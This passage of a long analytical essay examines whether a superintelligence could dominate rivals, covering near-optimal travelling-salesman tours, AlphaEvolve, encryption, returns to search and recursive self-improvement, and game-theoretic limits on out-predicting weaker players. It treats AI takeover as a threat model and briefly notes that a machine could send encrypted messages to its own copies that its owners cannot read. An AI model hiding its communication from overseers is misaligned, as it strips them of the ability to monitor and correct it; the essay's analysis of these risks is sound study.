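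His main conclusion holds after these corrections, but NP-hardness is still a good reason to expect trouble with large or awkward cases. It doesn't determine how much better one optimiser can be than another on the cases that matter, which depends on headroom.

### Headroom in very large tours

For the travelling salesman problem, researchers have measured precisely how much room for improvement remains. Cook, in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, says that P ≠ NP would rule out good performance only as the number of cities goes to infinity. In his view, the many people who conclude that realistic cases can't be solved are ignoring nearly 70 years of mathematical work. In 1949 Julia Robinson described the challenge as finding the best tour for about 50 cities.

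The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page describes a tour of 1,904,711 towns, villages and Antarctic research bases. The best known tour, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is about 7,515,756 km long, 44 metres shorter than the previous record. A calculation from 2007 proves that no tour can be shorter than about 7,512,218 km, so a perfect optimiser could shorten it by at most 3,538 km, or 0.047%. Between June 2003 and October 2025, researchers shortened the record by 0.036%.

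Mathematicians can calculate such a lower limit without knowing the shortest tour. They give each link between two stops a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means the salesman uses it and 0 means he doesn't. In any tour, the values of the links at each stop add up to 2, because he arrives once and leaves once. A computer then finds the lowest total distance that satisfies this rule, allowing fractions such as half a link. Every real tour also satisfies the rule, so none can be shorter than this total.

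The rule alone may give a poor limit. Suppose there are two groups of three towns, with 1 km between towns in the same group and 100 km between towns in different groups. The rule permits two separate triangles totalling 6 km, which don't form a tour. Mathematicians add a second rule, that the links between any group of towns and the rest must add up to at least 2. The lowest total is now 204 km, the length of the shortest real tour. For large problems, they keep adding rules like this to raise the limit.

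A company competing on delivery costs needs a good tour, but it doesn't need proof that the tour is the shortest. Finding a good tour usually takes much less work than proving that a tour is the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* page describes a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a tour within about an hour that was only 0.09% longer than the shortest, and he found the shortest the next day. Proving that it was the shortest took about 44 years of processor time, spread over three months.

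Searching for a proof sometimes leads to a better route. The University of Waterloo reports that, in a problem with 57,912 Dutch monuments, this search shortened Helsgaun's tour by 131 metres, and combining the two tours saved another 185 metres. The journey is about 20,253 km, so the total saving was less than 0.002%.

Researchers have obtained similar results for tours through the stars. The University of Waterloo's *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020) compares its guarantee to knowing that a drive from New York to Los Angeles is within half a city block of the shortest route. For 265,637,087 stars, Applegate, Cook and Helsgaun proved that a tour was at most 0.023% longer than the shortest. For a still larger set, Applegate and colleagues could prove only that the tour was within 0.38% of the shortest, but they attribute this to a weak lower bound on the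 shortest tour's length and think their tour is probably much better.

| Tour | Number of stops | Most that a perfect optimiser could save |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean bars | 81,998 | 0% |
| Places around the world | 1,904,711 | 0.047% |
| Stars, smaller set | 2,079,471 | 0.0007% |
| Stars, larger set | 265,637,087 | 0.023% |

A superintelligence would have almost no advantage on these problems, because its competitors would be people using programs like Helsgaun's, which are already close to the best possible. It might still find good tours faster, which would matter to a delivery company whose orders change every few minutes.

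### Headroom elsewhere

The travelling salesman problem isn't typical, because mathematicians have studied it intensively for decades and it has an exact objective function. The complexity theorist in the debate with Gwern thought computers' solutions to problems such as airline scheduling would always be extremely far from the best. The results for large tours show that NP-hardness alone doesn't imply this, but they don't show that airlines' schedules are close to the best, since real schedules involve crews, repairs, weather and uncertain demand.

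Another way to look for headroom is to set a new optimiser to work on problems that experts have already tried to solve. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. The company reported several results:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
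- A faster version of one operation used in training its Gemini models sped up that operation by 23% and cut the total training time by 1%.
- AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, based on work by Volker Strassen in 1969, needed 49.
- On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

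These are the company's own figures, and most of the gains are small. The first two could still be worth a lot of money to a company as large as Google. The second also shows how a bottleneck limits the benefit of an improvement, since a 23% gain in one operation became a 1% gain overall. The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows when a program applies the method repeatedly to larger tables, reaching about 19% after ten rounds.

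AlphaEvolve needs a test that scores each attempt automatically. Many of the tasks in Bostrom's scenario, such as winning political support or planning a military campaign, have no such test, and nobody can calculate a limit for them as mathematicians can for tours. The room for improvement could be much larger than in routing, because human methods are cruder, or it could be small, because the outcomes depend heavily on chance. In March 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet suggested more generally that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, according to Noahpinion, a blog by the economist Noah Smith.

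The first half of premise 2 holds, because hardness doesn't stop one optimiser from being better than another. The second half, that today's methods leave plenty of room for improvement, is false for large travelling-salesman tours, partly true for computer code and unproven for most of the skills a machine would need to take control.

### Encryption as a defence

In all these examples, both sides face the same problem, but encryption lets the weaker side set a problem for the stronger one. The defender picks a secret key at random. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, while adding almost nothing to the defender's work. If the attacker's computers become a million times faster, the defender can offset this by adding 20 bits.

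That holds only if the attacker has no better method than guessing. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product seems to be hard, though nobody has proved that it is. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could recover the primes efficiently, so governments and companies have started to replace RSA.

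Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that encryption is safe. It would show that some cases of certain problems are hard, but a cipher needs nearly every random key to be hard to find. The cipher must also be easy to undo for anyone who has the key, which rules out many of the hardest problems. The complexity theorist in the debate with Gwern pointed out that ciphers therefore tend to rest on problems that are easier than many that arise naturally.

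Human experts have broken systems that once looked secure. For example, programmers used MD5 to produce short fingerprints of files, and in 2004 researchers showed how to make two different files with the same fingerprint. A superintelligence might find similar flaws in today's systems.

The one-time pad is an old encryption method that doesn't depend on computational hardness. The sender combines the message with a random key that is just as long. For every possible message of that length, there is a key that would have produced the same encrypted text, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns only the length. But the sender and receiver have to exchange the key safely beforehand and can never reuse it.

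Attackers usually avoid the mathematics. Gwern describes how, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to bug them, tapped the private cables between Google's data centres and deliberately weakened a security standard. He concludes that the difficulty of factoring large numbers is often one of the least important influences on a system's security.

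The complexity theorist replied that people who understood the danger could build much simpler devices. If two people each had a machine that could only edit text and encrypt it, an attacker would have to break the cipher or get physical access to a machine, so the defenders would know what to guard. Gwern doubted that the defenders would build the devices without mistakes or keep every intruder out.

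*10 quick takes about AGI* accepts that some ciphers may defeat even a superintelligence, but considers this irrelevant because an AI that could take its victims and their computers apart atom by atom wouldn't need the keys to their bitcoin wallets. But this assumes that the AI already has overwhelming physical power, and encryption could matter a great deal before then. It could keep the AI from reading its opponents' plans, stealing their money or giving orders in their name, and it would let members of an alliance like Omohundro's coordinate in private.

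Encryption would protect a machine's secrets from people just as well. If a machine sent encrypted messages to copies of itself, its owners could cut the connection but might never find out what the messages contained. Cryptography can also make a player's moves unpredictable to a stronger opponent (see "How much stronger a player must be to beat every weaker one").

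## How much extra search and self-improvement buy

Premise 3 of the case for domination is that extra search and self-improvement keep bringing large gains well past the human level. An optimiser with spare resources can examine more candidates or improve its search method. Fairly simple formulas give the return on examining more candidates, which depends on how widely their scores vary. The return on improving the search method depends on how fast further improvements get harder to find, and the evidence on that is recent and rough.

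### The best of many candidates

Suppose an employer tests a pool of applicants and hires whoever scores highest. The scores follow a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of applicants score between 85 and 115. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far above average the best of n applicants will be, in standard deviations:

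expected best ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The best of 100 applicants is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, a score of 138. The best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above, or 158, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above, or 173. Multiplying the pool by 100 adds 20 points the first time but only 15 the second.

To see why, let F(x) be the chance that one applicant scores x or less. The chance that all n do so is F(x)^n, and *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* notes that this holds for any distribution, not just the normal one. Chen and Tyler (1999), in *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples*, found that the expected best lies very close to the score at which this chance reaches 0.5264. That is roughly the score that one applicant in n exceeds. On a normal curve, the share of applicants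 more than x standard deviations above average shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). Setting this share equal to 1/n gives:

x ≈ √(2 × ln n)

The result is somewhat too high (3.0 instead of 2.5 for 100 applicants), but it shows how the gain grows. Picking the best of n candidates takes about log2 n bits of optimisation power, so the gain over the average grows only as the square root of the number of bits.

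Extra candidates help more under some other distributions. With a power law of exponent 2, a share 1/x² of candidates score above x, for any x of at least 1. A quarter score above 2, and one in 10,000 scores above 100. The typical best score among n candidates is the x at which 1/x² equals 1/n, which is √n. A hundredfold increase in candidates therefore raises the typical best score tenfold, however many there were to begin with.

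If the scores are instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of n scores is n/(n + 1) on average, so extra search soon adds almost nothing to it.

| Candidates | Normal curve (standard deviations above average) | Power law with exponent 2 (typical best) | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 (average best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 100 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,000 | 0.999999 |

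Scores tend towards a normal curve when they are the sum of many small, independent contributions, as is roughly true of the total usefulness of a randomly packed suitcase. Long tails appear where contributions multiply or where success leads to more success, as with book sales and the returns on start-up companies. A power law often fits the top end of these distributions fairly well. The quality of a delivery route has a fixed upper limit, and the best existing methods already get very nearly to it.

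Nobody knows which curve describes the quality of plans for gaining power over others. If a leader examines 10,000 plans and a rival examines 100, the leader's best plan is about 1.4 standard deviations better than the rival's under the normal curve, but ten times as good under the power law.

The curve determines only the size of the lead. If no two plans tie, the chance of having the better plan depends only on how many draws each side gets, as with the randomly scored packings. Here the leader has the better plan about 99% of the time under either curve. Falling returns therefore give the weaker side little protection in a contest where the better plan wins even by a narrow margin.

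These figures are for blind draws. A search can do much better if it builds on what it has found. Suppose a breeder picks the best of 100 plants, grows 100 variants of it, picks the best of those, and so on for ten rounds. If the variants always differ from their parent by the same standard deviation, each round adds about 2.5 standard deviations, for a total of 25. The best of 1,000 blind draws would be only 3.2 standard deviations above average. This advantage is why evolution and systems such as AlphaEvolve work in rounds, although in practice the breeder's gains would shrink as the good variations ran out.

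### Computing power and playing strength

Board games show what extra search is worth against an opponent. Jones (2021) used the game of Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved copies at different stages of training and had them play one another about 700 million times.

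At first, training made no difference. Then each tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 Elo points, until the program played perfectly. By the Elo formula, a 500-point advantage means scoring about 95% against the weaker player. By Jones's rule of thumb, a player with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two-thirds of the games.

Jones notes that a much simpler game gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. He suggests that a Hex program may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power, but he treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

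Perfect play took more computing power than beating an opponent. Each extra row and column multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven. If that pattern continued on larger boards, a million times more computing power would allow perfect play on boards only about seven rows and columns larger. A program with the same millionfold advantage over its opponent would win nearly every game on a board that neither could play perfectly.

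Programs can also use computing power while they play, by looking at more possible continuations before each move. Jones found that ten times more training let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of this thinking time, down to the limit of looking at only a single position. When a trained program was given more thinking time, its strength rose along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalysed his data and found that a formula for curves with bends could predict how strength would change with further thinking time.

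*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results by Neumann and Gros in Connect Four and Pentago. In both games, as in Hex, the odds of winning grew as a power of the amount of computation.

Better methods can be worth more than better hardware. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares two chess programs. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. The later Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 and ran at 2.4 billion, so it was about 500 points stronger with a fifth of the computing power. Deep Blue's speed figure leaves out the special chess chips that did most of its searching.

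These games have fixed rules, involve no luck and are easy to practise. In such games, at least, a player with far more computing power reliably wins, and this can remain true well past the human level. But each further tenfold increase in computing power costs ten times as much as the one before, and a rival who can afford the same increase catches up.

### When search improves the searcher

An AI that improves its own algorithms might avoid that cost. Let A be the efficiency of its algorithms, so that a system with A = 2 gets twice as much done on the same computers. The usual model, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines in detail, is:

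rate of improvement = k × A^r

The constant k sets the pace, and r shows how much the current level helps or hinders further progress. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, its annual growth rate when it reaches 100 is 1% with r = 0.5, 10% with r = 1, and 100% with r = 1.5. The growth rate rises over time only if r is greater than 1. In that case, a leader's proportional lead over a follower using the same methods widens, whereas it shrinks if r is less than 1.

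The value of r depends on two opposing effects. In the economist Charles Jones's model of research, progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1 − β), where L is research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Now suppose AI does the research on a fixed number of computers. A system that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of itself, so L is proportional to A. The two powers of A combine to give r = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates if the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of the work, which happens when λ is greater than β.

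Thorstad's evidence that research gets harder shows that β is greater than zero, but not that it exceeds λ. His figures for computer chips can also support the case for acceleration. The eighteenfold rise in research effort accompanied about 21 doublings of the number of transistors on a chip, so each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the last. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling could also have doubled the number of researchers. They would still have needed new factories, money and transistors that could be shrunk further, so this calculation shows only that the rising difficulty of research wouldn't by itself stop an acceleration.

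Yudkowsky's term for what r represents is "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which he compares to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. He describes three corresponding possibilities for AI: a fizzle, a steady burn that speeds up the world economy, and an explosion.

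Some argue that self-improvement will fizzle out because most search spaces are so vast that performance grows only with the logarithm of effort. An AI that invests a million units of work then gets back about 14 units, and reinvesting those adds almost nothing. Yudkowsky replies that history shows no single law of this kind. Scientific papers have multiplied without an obvious increase in the pace of change, but chip speeds have grown faster than Intel's spending on research.

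He expects large returns because an AI could reinvest in its own mind, whereas people can only add more people. He thinks larger, faster or better-designed minds would achieve much more than additional ones, since no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual work. This makes strong returns plausible, but it doesn't show how hard the next design would be to find.

### How long each cycle takes

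The time between improvements matters as much as their size. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 further fissions (k = 1.0006). The reaction doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to give the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky makes the same point about investments. Gaining 0.1% every hour beats a hundredfold gain once a year, because it compounds to about 6,300-fold over the year.

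*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a cycle the "generation time" and shows that it limits the most extreme forecasts. In the equation above, any r greater than 1 makes A infinite after a finite time. But an AI builds its successor in steps, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. A can therefore become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

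For example, suppose computers double in speed every 18 months and then take over the research that makes them faster. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, the one after that 4.5, and so on, so speed would become infinite after 36 months. If no doubling could take less than three months, computers would be only 16 times as fast after three years, though still doubling every three months. A rival six months behind could then have a quarter of the leader's speed.

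In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation based on recent trends in which fully automating software research and 5% of work elsewhere produced infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads quickly enough. The minimum generation time makes infinite growth doubtful, but it doesn't rule out a period of very rapid growth before the model breaks down.

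### What AI companies measured in 2026

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives figures on how much AI was helping to build AI. In one test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

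Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speedup as a real-world gain, because its size depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. There was less room in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. There, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of this code and let each spend up to $10,000. AI agents have made only small contributions to the speedrun so far. METR very roughly estimated that a person needs 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, most of them spent on ideas that failed.

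Models have also improved less clearly at choosing what to work on than at doing the work. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for a model from November 2025. But in 127 cases where the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

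Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. In September 2026 it reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. This fits Thorstad's point about bottlenecks.

Spending on AI research assistants rose steeply over the same months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, but it doesn't measure research output.

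### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to put numbers on the whole loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more human researchers or computers. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms

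They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. From past data, they estimate the return to research at about 1, meaning that 10% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 10% more efficient. The third quantity is about 6.5 on their scale. For each point gained on the index to lead to another, it must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, which makes algorithms about 15% more efficient and so adds the next point.

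They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when AI had no clearly proven benefit for engineers, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point. With the paper's other figures, a one-point gain then leads to a further gain of a little over half a point, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on. The feedback would roughly double the benefit of any improvement from outside but wouldn't keep going by itself.

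This conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. If the higher figure were right and research inputs had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. They also think the gain from each point has been rising. On the other hand, they think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and says its researchers can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

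One of the largest unknowns is whether more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computers to run experiments on. If thought can't replace experiments, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

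An acceleration could also be brief. An algorithm that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, so AI might exhaust the easy improvements, and progress would then depend on parts of the work where AI helps much less. Premise 3 is well supported for games and some programming tasks, but unproven for self-improvement as a whole.

Even a lasting acceleration might not extend to every skill. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think the narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate first, because a computer can check their results quickly and with few resources. An AI might then pull far ahead of its rivals in software while remaining close to them in political persuasion.

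## How much stronger a player must be to beat every weaker one

In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails and then show their choices. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the choices agree and loses a point if they differ. A good judge of people can do well at this, because most people fall into patterns. But choosing by tossing a fair coin protects a player, just as the die protected the mathematician's neighbour at rock-paper-scissors. A child who did this would break even on average against a superintelligence.

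The child's defence is a counterexample to premise 4 of the case for domination, that weaker rivals can't defend themselves against a much more capable opponent. How far the example generalises depends on the game, whether the weaker player can randomise, and how much memory each side has.

### The minimax guarantee

Matching pennies is unusually even for a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a less even one, a guard can watch only one of two storerooms each night. A thief who enters the unwatched room takes goods worth 3 from the first room or 1 from the second. If the guard always watches the first room, the thief can take 1 every night from the second. If she chooses at random each night, watching the first room with probability 3/4, he can expect to take 3/4 a night from either room. He can guarantee himself the same average by entering the first room with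 probability 1/4. Neither can improve on this if the other plays well, so 3/4 is the value of the game.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has such a value. Let u(i, j) be the first player's payoff when she uses action i and her opponent uses action j. Let p and q be the probabilities with which each of them chooses their actions. The minimax theorem is:

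max over p of min over j of Σ_i p_i u(i, j) = min over q of max over i of Σ_j q_j u(i, j)

The left side is the highest average the first player can guarantee herself, and the right side is the lowest average her opponent can hold her to. The guarantee holds however intelligent the opponent is, even if he knows her probabilities, as long as he can't see the outcome of each draw before he moves.

A player whose moves the opponent can foresee can guarantee no more than the best worst-case payoff among her single actions. In matching pennies she loses 1 every round instead of breaking even, and the guard loses 1 a night instead of 3/4. A stronger player can gain at most this difference by predicting a weaker one who otherwise plays well.

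### A learner that is nearly as safe

The guard has to know what the rooms contain to find the right probabilities. The multiplicative-weights rule does nearly as well without solving the game in advance. The player gives each action a weight of 1 and then repeats these steps every round:

1. Choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. Work out the payoff, x, that each action would have earned in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1.
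3. Multiply each action's weight by e^(ηx).

The number η sets how fast the player learns. With N actions and T rounds, a good choice is √(8 × ln N ÷ T). The player's expected average payoff is then below that of the best single action, chosen with hindsight, by at most:

√(ln N ÷ 2T)

With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.061, so a payoff of 1 raises an action's weight by about 6%. The shortfall is at most about 0.015 a round.

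The proof follows the total weight, which starts at N. In a round where the player's expected payoff is g, the total grows by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8). If G is the player's expected total payoff, the final weight is therefore at most N × e^(ηG + η²T/8). It is also at least e^(ηG\*), where G\* is the total payoff of the best single action, because that action alone has this much weight. Comparing the two gives:

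G\* − G ≤ ln N ÷ η + ηT ÷ 8

In the example, each term on the right is about 76, which makes 152 points over 10,000 rounds.

The minimax theorem turns this into a guarantee against any opponent. Whatever mix of actions the opponent uses over the whole match, some single action earns at least the value of the game against that mix, so the learner averages at most about 0.015 below the value. Luck typically changes that average by no more than another 0.005.

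Computer scientists call this no-regret learning because the average shortfall approaches zero with more rounds. Extra actions raise the limit on that shortfall only slightly, to 0.021 with 10,000 actions. The number of rounds matters more. With 100 actions and only 100 rounds, the limit is 0.15. A player who sees only her own payoff, and not what the other actions would have earned, needs far more rounds for a similar guarantee.

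### Players who can't toss coins during the game

A stronger player has more to exploit if the weaker one can't randomise afresh each round. Game theorists model a player with this limit as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the current state and the opponent's move determine the next state. A two-state machine could play heads until its opponent plays tails, and then play tails for ever.

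A player may still pick the machine at random before the match. For example, she could toss a coin 100 times, store the results in a 100-state machine and have it repeat them endlessly. A rival with unlimited memory could record the first 100 moves and win every round after that. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how many states a rival needs to benefit from being larger.

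Ben-Porath proved that when a machine with n states plays a stronger one with m states, the long-run average payoff approaches the value of the game as n grows, provided that (ln m) ÷ n goes to zero. This condition holds when m is any polynomial in n, so in the limit a rival with n² or even n^10 states gains nothing from its extra states.

Ben-Porath's 1991 working paper of the same title sets out the proof. The weaker player stores n random moves, as above. The stronger machine starts each pass through them in one of its m states, and that state determines its method of betting on the next n moves. The chance that a given method does much better than expected against random moves shrinks exponentially with n. If m grows more slowly than that chance shrinks, probably none of the m methods will succeed.

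A given method has at most about a two-in-a-billion chance of guessing at least 60% of 1,000 stored coin tosses. A machine with a million states has a million methods, so the chance that at least one of them does this well is at most about 0.2%.

*On finite strategy sets for finitely repeated zero-sum games* (2003) considers a player who can randomise only among a limited number of strategies, against an unrestricted opponent. The weaker player can play optimally with strategies that ignore the opponent's moves.

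### Testing hypotheses about the opponent

With enough states, the stronger machine wins. Ben-Porath's version has a plan for every possible n-state opponent. It starts with the plan for the first machine on a list, playing the best reply to each move that machine would make. If the opponent makes a different move, Ben-Porath's machine switches to a plan that fits everything the opponent has done so far. The same plan beats any two opponents that never behave differently. Eventually the machine reaches a plan that correctly predicts all the opponent's remaining moves, and from then on the opponent gets only what a predictable player can get.

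A player needs an enormous machine to beat every weaker rival, because there are so many possible opponents. Against 100-state rivals at matching pennies, Ben-Porath's construction allows the stronger player about 10^432 states.

Neyman (1997), in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, found a much smaller machine that guesses the opponent's moves without trying to identify the opponent. The player draws a random list of n predicted moves and a random point in the list to loop back to. She plays the best reply to each prediction and keeps looping as long as the predictions are correct. When one is wrong, she moves to the next random list.

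In matching pennies, the chance that all n predictions are right is 1 in 2^n. After n correct predictions, an n-state opponent must return to a recent state, and the chance that the loop starts at the right place is at least 1 in n. Against a 10-state opponent, each ten-state list therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 in 10,240. A player with 51,200 such lists, or 512,000 states, finds a winning loop more than 99% of the time. The proof allows about five million rounds for the search, though most wrong lists would fail within a round or two.

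A machine needs at least 2^n states to beat every weaker player. The weaker player can store any of 2^n sequences of n coin tosses. Suppose the stronger machine has learned to predict the stored sequence perfectly. Its state at the start of a pass through the sequence fixes its first prediction. Because that prediction matches the toss the machine then sees, the starting state also fixes the second prediction, and so on to the end. Each starting state can therefore match only one sequence, so 2^n sequences need at least 2^n states. For n = 100, that is about 10^30.

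Makarov (2020) studied matching pennies under another name in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* and found nearly the same figures, with 2^n states necessary and sufficient up to polynomial factors. But according to a comment on the paper's listing, an anonymous reviewer pointed out that others had already proved all its main results in a more general form.

### Partial prediction

*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) gives the threshold for games in general. To be sure of predicting an n-state rival whatever the payoffs, the stronger machine needs roughly m^n states, where m is the number of moves available to the player with fewer moves. In rock-paper-scissors, that is about 3^n states. The advantage doesn't appear suddenly at the threshold, since in matching pennies a machine with about 1.999^n states already wins nearly every round.

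For smaller machines, Neyman and Spencer use a limit based on information. A machine with m states can carry at most log2 m bits about the stored sequence from one pass to the next. If it then guesses wrong on a share e of the n rounds, a list of its mistakes takes at most n × H(e) bits on average, where:

H(e) = −e × log2 e − (1 − e) × log2 (1 − e)

Its starting state and the list of mistakes together determine all n tosses, so log2 m + n × H(e) must be at least n. For a weaker player with 1,000 stored coin tosses, this gives the following limits:

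| States of the stronger machine | Bits of memory | Most rounds it can win on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 56% |
| About 10^30 | 100 | 68% |
| About 10^150 | 500 | 89% |
| About 10^301 | 1,000 | 100% |

The middle rows are upper limits. Neyman and Spencer left open how much of the advantage a machine of intermediate size can achieve.

### How many rounds prediction takes

If a match lasts no more than n rounds, an n-state player can store a fresh coin toss for every round, and no rival can gain anything. *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) studies longer matches against an unlimited rival. According to Neyman and Spencer, such a rival can predict an n-state player once the number of rounds is much larger than n × log n. Neyman conjectured that even an unlimited rival gains nothing in matches much shorter than this, but nobody had proved it when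 Neyman and Spencer wrote in 2008.

The figure n × log n comes from counting the possible opponents. *The complexity of interacting automata* (Gossner, Hernández and Peretz, 2016) shows that a machine's total unpredictability, in bits, can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of strategies that machines of its size can follow. For 100 states and two moves, the paper's count gives about 2^911 strategies, so the limit is about 911 bits.

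A rival with unlimited computing power could list all of these strategies and always predict the move that most of the remaining ones would make. Each mistake would eliminate at least half the list, so the rival would make at most about 910 mistakes. It would win at least 90% of the rounds in a 10,000-round match and at least 99.9% in a million-round one. A machine that only repeats 100 stored tosses has 100 bits of unpredictability, so a machine that reacts to its opponent can be much harder to predict.

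### States and bits

A rival that needs 10^30 states seems impossible to build, and even a far smaller one may not be worth building. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) studies games in which each state a player uses lowers its score. If the penalty were a billionth of a point per state per round, going from an even result to a certain win against a 30-state player would gain one point a round but take more than a billion states, so the penalty would exceed the gain. Each state the weaker player added would double the stronger player's penalty.

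But a real computer can have many more states without needing proportionally more resources. A memory of 100 bits can be in 2^100 states, or about 10^30, and an ordinary phone has billions of bits. Nobody could write out a table of what to do in each of those 10^30 states, but a short program can do the same job.

*Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (Fortnow and Whang, 1994) describes a program that eventually wins every round of matching pennies against any finite automaton. Its computing time and the number of rounds it needs both grow only polynomially with the opponent's size. The program plays a fixed test sequence and uses the replies to work out which state the opponent is probably in. For each pattern of replies it keeps a winning continuation, which it extends one move at a time. A loss shows that it has treated two different states as the same, so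 it lengthens the test sequence to tell them apart. With an n-state opponent this can happen at most n(n − 1)/2 times, or 4,950 times for 100 states. After a long enough run of wins, the program finds the repeating pattern in its own moves and plays it for ever. If n isn't given, the program starts by assuming two states and doubles the number whenever the assumption fails.

Ben-Porath's theorem therefore protects the weaker player much less than the word "exponential" suggests. The weaker player needs 100 bits to store 100 coin tosses, and its rival needs about as many to record them, so a rival with somewhat more memory and a sensible program can win.

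This result applies only to automata that make no random choices during the match. Neyman calls the zero-sum theory "trivial" when automata can randomise as they play, because an automaton with a single state can break even by tossing a fair coin each round. A much more capable player gains from prediction only when the weaker one has no fresh random numbers or doesn't use them.

### Games with partly shared interests

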